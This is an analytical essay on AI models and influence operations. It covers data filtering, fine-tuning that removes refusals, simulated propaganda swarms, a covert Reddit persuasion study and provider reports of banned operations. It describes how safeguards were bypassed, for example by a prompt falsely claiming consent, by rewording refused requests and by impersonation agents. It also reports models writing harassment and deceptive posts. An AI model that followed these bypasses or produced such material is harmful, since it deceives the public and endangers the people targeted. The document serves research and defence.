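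The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered models did, and performed about as well on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, these models still knew less about the topics than an unfiltered model. By the researchers' comparison, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as earlier methods.

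The attack's ten thousand steps took little computing, about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The researchers think finding good training material would be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. The researchers used small models that were not trained as chatbots, and tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

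Partially filtering pretraining data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

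### Why filtering is a poor fit for propaganda

O'Brien and colleagues, who did not test propaganda, hypothesize that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, such as how to modify a virus, because developers can remove those documents. Filtering has not reliably removed toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which are tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge. In some tests by other researchers, models trained without toxic text resisted certain jailbreaks less well than unfiltered models did.

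Tests of other tendencies have had similar results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that data filtering slightly improved models' behaviour at first, but most of this advantage disappeared after the later stages of training.

Propaganda depends mostly on ordinary writing skill. To write as a parent worried about a dark bus stop, a model needs training text that shows how parents talk, what local councils do and how people complain online. Forums, novels and newspapers all provide this. A developer could delete every known troll-farm post from the training data and the model would still have the skill. To remove the skill, the developer would have to discard so much everyday writing that the model would be useless for most honest work.

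The operator also supplies the information the model lacks. Every request in InfoOps Bench contained the claim the model was asked to promote. A model that had never seen the claim in training could still write a post promoting it, just as the filtered models could answer questions using an abstract.

Filtering propaganda out of training data could make a model worse at spotting it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. The paper distinguishes this from removing a field such as medicine, where a model can still learn to refuse questions because the whole subject is unfamiliar. Propaganda is closer to toxicity, because the same words can be harmless in another context. A platform that uses an AI model to find coordinated posts needs one trained on many of them.

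Some knowledge used in influence operations, such as technical methods for hiding links between fake accounts, may be easier to isolate. Removing text about these methods might make a model less helpful to a beginner, but would hardly hinder a consultancy whose staff already know them.

There is also a political objection to filtering training data. Ball and Hackemann warn that filters based on AI models can remove viewpoints as well as facts, and that changes to a public dataset can affect every developer who later trains on it, without their knowledge. People can remove a censor's refusals from an open-weight model, but restoring a viewpoint the model never encountered would be much harder. This durability makes filtering attractive for information about biological weapons, but it is a reason not to filter political text.

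### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could modify the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities, and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

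The results were below o3's on most tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study did not cover persuasion or influence operations. It covered two of the three areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's process for managing severe risks. OpenAI had decided in April 2025 to handle persuasion outside the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures for doing so: the written rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

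One outside expert told Fortune (2025) that that decision was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another, who asked to remain anonymous, thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

That argument makes sense for ChatGPT, where OpenAI can close an account, but it is much weaker for gpt-oss. OpenAI can't investigate conversations on someone else's computer, and Wallace and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove the trained behaviour. The measures meant to cover persuasion therefore offer little protection once the model is public.

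The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods at OpenAI's request. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but did not disclose the thresholds that would have led it to classify the model as high-risk. METR's task was limited to catastrophic risks, so its review did not check the decision to leave out persuasion. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

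### The case for and against open release

Supporters of open release emphasise that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and that a small business can adapt one to a language that large providers neglect. Researchers can also study an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the weights to find the refusal pattern, and tests of tamper resistance require it too.

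Open models also spread power more widely. They give customers an alternative if a provider raises its prices, withdraws a model or changes its political slant. This limits how much any one company or government can censor through alignment.

Opponents of open release point out that it is irreversible. A provider can fix a closed model when someone discovers a new form of misuse, but it can't recall copies of an open one. After the release, it has to rely on the model's trained refusals, which are easy to remove.

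Releasing one more open model probably adds little to the risk of fake comments and short posts, because thousands of uncensored models are already available and many can write them believably. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a model that could do something new for an operator, such as manage hundreds of accounts for months without supervision.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models. Each developer's model could be only slightly more capable than the last one released, while the series as a whole made a dangerous ability available to everyone. To detect this kind of gradual increase in the ability to run influence operations, developers would have to measure that ability in altered versions of their models before releasing the weights.

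## Experiments with models on simulated and real social networks

Refusal tests don't show what happens after a model answers, so researchers have let language models run accounts, mostly on simulated social networks and once on a real forum. Measuring the effect of alignment would require running the same experiment with an aligned model and a less aligned one. None of the four experiments below did this, although one compared models before and after training that tended to make them less truthful.

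### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that groups of AI agents will take over much of the work of influence operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to other users' reactions in real time. A swarm needs little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once. Platforms often detect fake accounts by their similar behavior, and a swarm would be harder to detect this way because its agents behave less alike.

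They consider false consensus the main danger. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand accounts that appear independent could sway them without a good argument. Swarms could also harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with text that later models are trained on.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also cite evidence that older, human-run operations achieved little. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to human operators being expensive and slow, which AI could overcome. But if the agency's problem was that it mostly reached a small group of users, cheaper writing alone would not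 solve it.

Most of the proposed remedies apply to platforms and the market for fake engagement, not to what models refuse. But the proposals also include having leading developers submit their models to standard tests of persuasion. Another recommendation is simulation, because defenders can't watch a hostile swarm make its decisions.

### Ten operators among fifty accounts

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 AI agents. Ten are operators assigned to run a campaign that promotes a candidate and spreads a hashtag nobody else knows at the start. The other forty play ordinary users, with profiles based on real accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users share the campaign's politics and half oppose it.

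In each round, an agent sees up to 100 posts, half of them from accounts it follows, and can post, comment, re-share or follow someone. The researchers ran 50 rounds at a time under three regimes:

- **Common goal:** the operators know their task but not who else is working on it.
- **Known teammates:** each operator also has a list of the other nine.
- **Collective decisions:** every five rounds, the operators also review their results and propose tactics. A separate agent then picks the five most popular proposals for everyone to follow.

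The table gives averages over three runs of each regime. Density is the share of possible links between operators that they used, and overlap measures how much pairs of operators re-shared the same posts.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
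| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as group deliberation. This is true of how densely the operators were connected, but for overlap and for the hashtag, telling agents who their teammates were produced less than half of the total gain.

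The operators may also have supported one another partly because the prompt told them to, and not only because of the names. The main text describes the agents as having no coordination guidelines, but an appendix describes the prompt for the second regime as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

More coordination increased re-shares from ordinary users but not comments, and it did not make the operators' audience more diverse. Over 80% of users who already agreed with the campaign took up the hashtag after seeing no more than ten operator posts that contained it. Opponents took longer to use it, and using a hashtag doesn't imply support for the candidate.

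All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. This training does not seem to have hindered the operators, which kept campaigning throughout. Orlando and colleagues report no refusals. The operators also recorded what they were doing, and one wrote that it would re-share a post because "it strongly supports my teammate's message".

Llama's training did not make the operators stop, even though those with a list of teammates had clear evidence of coordination. Other models may behave differently, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it refused to run a whole campaign. The task was also fairly mild, because volunteers openly promote candidates and hashtags in every election.

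### IO Factory and directional lift

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates much larger campaigns. Its main runs have 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, and a test of the system's capacity had ten times as many of each. A manager agent, which never posts, sends the operators private guidance. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the swarm forecast.

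A campaign goes through ten phases. The operators first study the population, devise narratives and set up their accounts. They then publish, relay one another's material to obscure its source, join civilians' conversations and amplify what they have posted. In the last three phases, they let the material circulate, the manager revises the plan, and the system evaluates the result. Each phase limits what the operators may do, so they can't publish campaign posts while still studying the population.

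Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian sees a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. A fixed rule then changes the score by:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the judged persuasiveness, τ the civilian's trust in the source, and u a weight for that civilian. The value of r falls when the civilian sees the same post again, λ sets how fast the attitude can change, d is the post's direction, and γ is the judge's confidence.

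Suppose a post attacks a public health agency, so d is −1. If p is 0.6, τ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.8 and the other two values are 1, the civilian's trust falls by 0.024 points. If r is 0.5 when the civilian sees the post a second time, trust falls by another 0.012 points.

Olejnik and colleagues run each simulation again without the operators and their manager, because civilians also influence one another. Directional lift is the difference between the average changes in the two runs, counted as positive if it favours the campaign. If trust falls by 0.5 points with the operators and by 0.2 without them, a campaign against trust has a lift of 0.3.

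Over 13 pairs of runs for each design, they found these lifts:

| Aim of the campaign | Directional lift (0–10 scale) | Viewings that changed a civilian's score |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three are statistically significant but small. The largest is about 3% of the scale, even though one account in eleven belonged to the campaign and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator. An operation might reach that share of accounts in a small forum but is unlikely to on a large platform.

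The size of the lift depends heavily on λ, a parameter of the update rule that the researchers chose. Doubling λ would roughly double the lift. The researchers state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is better suited to showing at which stage of a campaign the movement occurs. In the first two campaigns, most of it came when the operators began to publish, whereas trust in public institutions moved most during amplification.

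The lift compares a campaign with no campaign, so it does not measure the effect of alignment. Researchers could measure that effect with the same system by adding a third run in which the operators use an uncensored copy of the model and everything else stays the same. Any extra lift in that run would be the lift that refusals had prevented. The difference might be small for Gemma 4 31B, the model used in the reported runs, because it complied with most requests in InfoOps Bench. A model that refuses more often would make a better test. Even then, the result would overstate the value of alignment unless the simulated operators could switch models after a refusal, as real operators can.

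### Training a model to win an audience

The operators in these simulations are told to run an influence campaign. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when nobody has a harmful aim and a model learns from what its audience likes.

In one experiment, two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

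El and Zou then fine-tuned the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new messages for false claims and other problems.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A trained model that was no more appealing than the original would win 50% of contests against it. "False content" means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

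| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter in the same task, while its posts became more popular. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama trained with text feedback and the rise in disinformation came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

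El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The models again became more persuasive and produced more populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches. Election disinformation did not rise on average, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of four cases. The evidence that competition for an audience makes models more populist is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them write more falsehoods.

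Some of the falsehoods are small. One source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. El and Zou call this disinformation, although nobody intended to deceive.

This result is awkward for alignment because no one intends to deceive. A candidate's staff might fine-tune a model every week on the statements that voters liked best. They never ask for a lie, and they may tell the model to stay truthful, as El and Zou did. If invented details win votes, the model learns to invent them anyway. This misleads the public much as a deliberate campaign would, but the platform has no malicious user to ban and the model has no harmful request to refuse.

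Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so competition may not be the only cause of the change. Comparing the model with one trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from learning which messages win.

El and Zou met one safeguard when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's system rejected the job because it involved elections. They met no such restriction on sales or social media engagement. Blocking a whole topic doesn't depend on detecting bad intent, so it can stop this kind of accident, but it also stops honest campaigns.

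### Whether simulated audiences behave like people

All three simulations rely on language models to play people. El and Zou tested whether this works for sales by showing real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation.

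That is good evidence that a model can learn from a simulated audience how to appeal to a real one, but it covers only product descriptions. One trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone, and buyers may not know whether such a detail is true. Political claims, however, are subject to challenge by opponents and fact-checkers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish a fabrication, which would make lying less successful than it was in the simulation.

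Simulated users look less convincing when researchers compare them with real online discussions. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) reports a test, based on three real events, of how well agents reproduced the stance and emotion of actual users. The agents scored 0.63 for stance and 0.61 for emotion on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

The choice of model can also change the outcome. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025), agents running on ChatGPT-4o gave in to the majority 19.45% of the time, compared with 3.13% for o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. A simulated campaign that relied on false consensus might therefore appear about six times as effective with ChatGPT-4o agents as with o1-mini agents.

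Alignment itself makes these audiences less realistic. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, aligned agents that discuss politics often drift towards consensus and lose the hostility of real platforms. Polite, agreeable models imitate angry voters poorly. Researchers can reduce the problem by taking a base model, which has no alignment training, and fine-tuning it on text from the population they want to imitate.

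A simulation that compares aligned and uncensored operators should use the same audience model in both runs. Otherwise, a difference in the results could come from the change in audience model.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

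*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned summary of their results, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Both conditions used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third condition, "community aligned", used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. "Aligned" here refers to the forum's style, not to safety training.

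For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the system posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
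| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Personal information made almost no difference, although collecting it was among the most criticised parts of the study. Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have made the model less persuasive, the opposite of what El and Zou found. The results may differ because El and Zou trained their models on the best of the models' own writing, whereas the Zurich team used comments from the forum.

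The comparison with human users probably overstates the models' persuasiveness, because it set casual human comments against the best of 16 model drafts. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding those that people later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one in 13. That is still well above the human rate, though the two figures are based on slightly different ways of counting comments.

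*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, adds that the study did not control for other bots, so some models may have been persuading other models. Visitors to ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually easy to persuade, and a delta doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted.

### A false assurance of consent

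The models' training did little to hinder this deceptive experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprinted the prompt for inferring users' personal details. The prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and instructed the model to "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Most of the users did not know the experiment existed.

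Pursuit describes this assurance as a way to bypass safety restrictions. That was probably its purpose, but it may not have been necessary. The summary includes no results without the assurance and no separate results for each model, so readers can't tell whether any of the models would have refused without it.

The content of the comments gave the models more evidence of misuse. In a public statement, the forum's moderators listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). When a chatbot writes in the first person about having been raped, the victim is invented, whatever the user's purpose. Developers could train models to refuse to write such testimony when the request makes clear that it will be posted in a real debate, but a request for a reply to a pasted post often won't make that clear.

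Human review did not stop these comments either. The researchers told the moderators that they had checked each one to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

The moderators replied that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and that a gap in the research did not entitle anyone to experiment on them. They also said the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without returning to the ethics committee. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) that study participants must know about the risks, even low ones.

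The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

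According to the researchers, users of the forum never complained that the comments might be AI-written. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts, and it had removed some before the researchers came forward. Thirteen accounts were still active when the moderators published their list.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method deceives nobody, but the original posters never see the new replies, so someone else has to judge whether the replies would have changed their minds.

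## What model providers report about misuse of their own models

Some people who run influence operations are customers of model providers, so the providers can observe real operations instead of simulating them. OpenAI has been publishing case studies of accounts it banned for influence operations since 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. These case studies give the closest view of what real operators ask a model to do, and they sometimes include requests the model refused.

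### A refusal and what followed

The clearest case is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025, after she had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her. Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings and use fake accounts to complain about the cost of living. Posing as foreign residents, they would email politicians to protest about her views on immigration. They would also stir up anger about American tariffs and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

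ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, whose purpose was explicit. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report. The report covered the same topics as the plan, except for Inner Mongolia, and included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found the hashtag next to memes about Takaichi on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. Those four did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the operators probably used another image generator.

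The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, since its accounts were posting by 27 October. It may also have lowered the quality of the early posts, because in November accounts began to use a more idiomatic version of the Japanese hashtag. ChatGPT might have suggested that wording at the start, but any fluent speaker might have done the same.

It is unclear which language model, if any, replaced ChatGPT. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if the claim is true, it is about the province's operations in general, so DeepSeek or Qwen may not have written the posts about Takaichi.

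Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. Videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views a month later, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and posts on X typically got no reaction. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. If that figure is right, the platforms probably did much more to hinder the campaign than ChatGPT did. OpenAI may also have missed posts that the platforms had already deleted.

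The organisation behind the campaign was large enough not to depend on any one tool. The user described 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. ChatGPT edited reports like these for the user, though it had refused to help plan the attack on Takaichi.

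### Comments that anyone might have written

Two other Chinese operations got much more help from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. When they asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, it refused to write personal attacks. It did supply the comments and comic strips they requested about data centres driving up household electricity bills. Fake accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

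Many Americans make this argument sincerely, and the operators took some of their material from a real regional newspaper. As with the fifty comments about a bus timetable, only the speakers' identities were false.

The operators of Tech and Tariffs mostly wanted comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy, and the cartoons were to show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated posts, and told ChatGPT to write whatever would benefit China. ChatGPT produced large batches of comments, including some that harassed Chinese dissidents and others that used antisemitic tropes about "Jewish capital". Missing context can't explain this failure, because the user had revealed the purpose and some of the text was abusive in itself. OpenAI's models had refused to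 insult Li Ying for one group of operators but wrote attacks on dissidents for another.

ChatGPT was more careful when the same operators asked it to design a system for monitoring people's posts. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale. It noted the irony that the operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why. The operators had to hide their location to reach ChatGPT, while capable Chinese models were free to download. They may have chosen ChatGPT because it wrote more natural English or because they preferred a familiar app. Some operators don't switch to an open-weight model as readily as a comparison of price and effort would suggest, so a refusal or a ban can still inconvenience them.

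### False fronts

The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has reported is "Dark Clark", whose operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly for office work. They used it to write reports to an unknown superior about their activities in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content.

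The operators appear to have controlled a sham think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these researchers wrote much of what the centre published. ChatGPT's contribution to the campaign itself was fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials.

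OpenAI gave Dark Clark a Category Five rating because of an episode in Peru, described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish outlet wrote about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators' main tool was an email from a fake official address. Such an email takes ten minutes to write by hand, so a refusal from ChatGPT would hardly have stopped them.

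The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", depended more on good writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, most of them on the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators also generated batches of English and Persian comments, which attracted little attention.

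Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. Refusal would therefore have hindered this operation more than it would have hindered Dark Clark. But freelance journalists ask for help with articles and pitches every day, and the model could not check whether the author existed. Editors could have checked, though one of the outlets, Daily Kos, does not review posts in the community section where a fake author published.

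OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### What Claude refused and what it wrote

In 2025, Anthropic exposed its first major misuse case, a commercial service that ran political personas for paying clients. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes how the service kept a structured record of each persona's activity and changing political stance to keep the persona's behaviour consistent over time. Anthropic identified at least four separate campaigns within the operation.

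Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes nine more operations. The company's models explicitly refused several requests, but the operators usually found a way to continue.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for a radio station that promoted Russia and attacked France. The operator wanted to name real people as militants to prompt action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected people from serious harm, unless the operator added the names by hand. Claude also objected to the political criteria in a scoring system for the station's staff, but the operator relabelled them in neutral terms and kept using them.

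In another case, a Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Claude recognised one fabricated dossier as political defamation and objected to language about psychological operations. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building, without needing an elaborate jailbreak.

Some requests succeeded without rewording. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts praising a government minister, and Claude wrote them even though the operator had told it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion, not a coordinated campaign. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, which shows how closely this work resembles ordinary, if dubious, marketing, but the instruction to hide the coordination made the purpose clear.

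In the most worrying case, people working for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They told the agent that it was now that person, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The agent continued even though its instructions showed the deception. Anthropic's newer models may behave better, since Claude Mythos Preview had refused to run a campaign in the company's tests. None of the nine operations used a model of the Mythos or Fable class.

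Claude models complied least often in the InfoOps Bench refusal tests, yet in these cases operators on several continents found them useful. The operators needed contracts, software, translations and rewritten news as well as false claims, and could rephrase the few requests that Claude refused.

### Fraud as translation work

Scammers use models in much the same way. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements and a chatbot built on OpenAI's models to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then used ChatGPT to translate and write messages that pressed victims to pay for a series of "tasks". They also used it to write daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment.

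A second network posed as lawyers who could recover money for scam victims. It most often asked for translations, and it also generated a fake New York State Bar Association membership card.

A model has little reason to refuse to translate a compliment or a legal notice, but it should have plenty of reason to refuse a request involving a list of victims with "kill" values or a forged professional card. OpenAI does not report a refusal in either of the last two cases. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this.

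### Requests, refusals and bans compared

The table covers the political cases in which the provider describes the requests in most detail.

| Operation | What the operators asked for | What the model refused | What it supplied | What ended their use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | A campaign plan, then edits to status reports | The plan | The edits | Ban by OpenAI |
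| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments, images, code and insults | Personal attacks on Li Ying | Comments and images about electricity prices | Ban by OpenAI |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments, cartoons and a monitoring system | Nothing outright, but it gave no advice on collecting data | Comments on tariffs, antisemitic tropes and harassment of dissidents | Ban by OpenAI |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, fake leaks and audio scripts | No known refusal | All three | Ban by OpenAI |
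| Bogus Bylines | Edited articles, pitches, reports and comments | No known refusal | All four | Ban by OpenAI |
| Central African radio | Scripts, staff contracts and accusations | Naming real people as militants | Scripts and contracts | Ban by Anthropic after a tip from investigators |
| Malaysian platform | Software, rewritten news and dossiers | Some defamatory material | Software, rewritten news and milder versions | Ban by Anthropic |
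| Kenyan posts | Batches of 50 posts | No known refusal | The posts | Ban by Anthropic after a tip from OpenAI |

The models refused some requests, usually for attacks on a named person, but no refusal in these cases ended the operator's use of the model. The provider's investigators ended it by banning the accounts.

### What a ban achieves

After a ban, an operator may open another account or switch to a different company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the persona service Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor whose operation, "A2Z", OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The timing is consistent with the actor moving to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, but they may have used both from the start.

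Anthropic found the Kenyan operator because OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. Another operator, in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. This operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines and 3 invented stories at a time from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of only three or four per account. New accounts were evidently a minor expense for this operator, much as Musser's cost model assumes.

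Larger organisations may use several providers. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs linking Dark Clark to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence operations. Anthropic linked the Central African operator to the same organisation. If both companies are right, Politology's staff were using ChatGPT in one part of the world and Claude in another, and losing access to one would not have stopped them from using the other.

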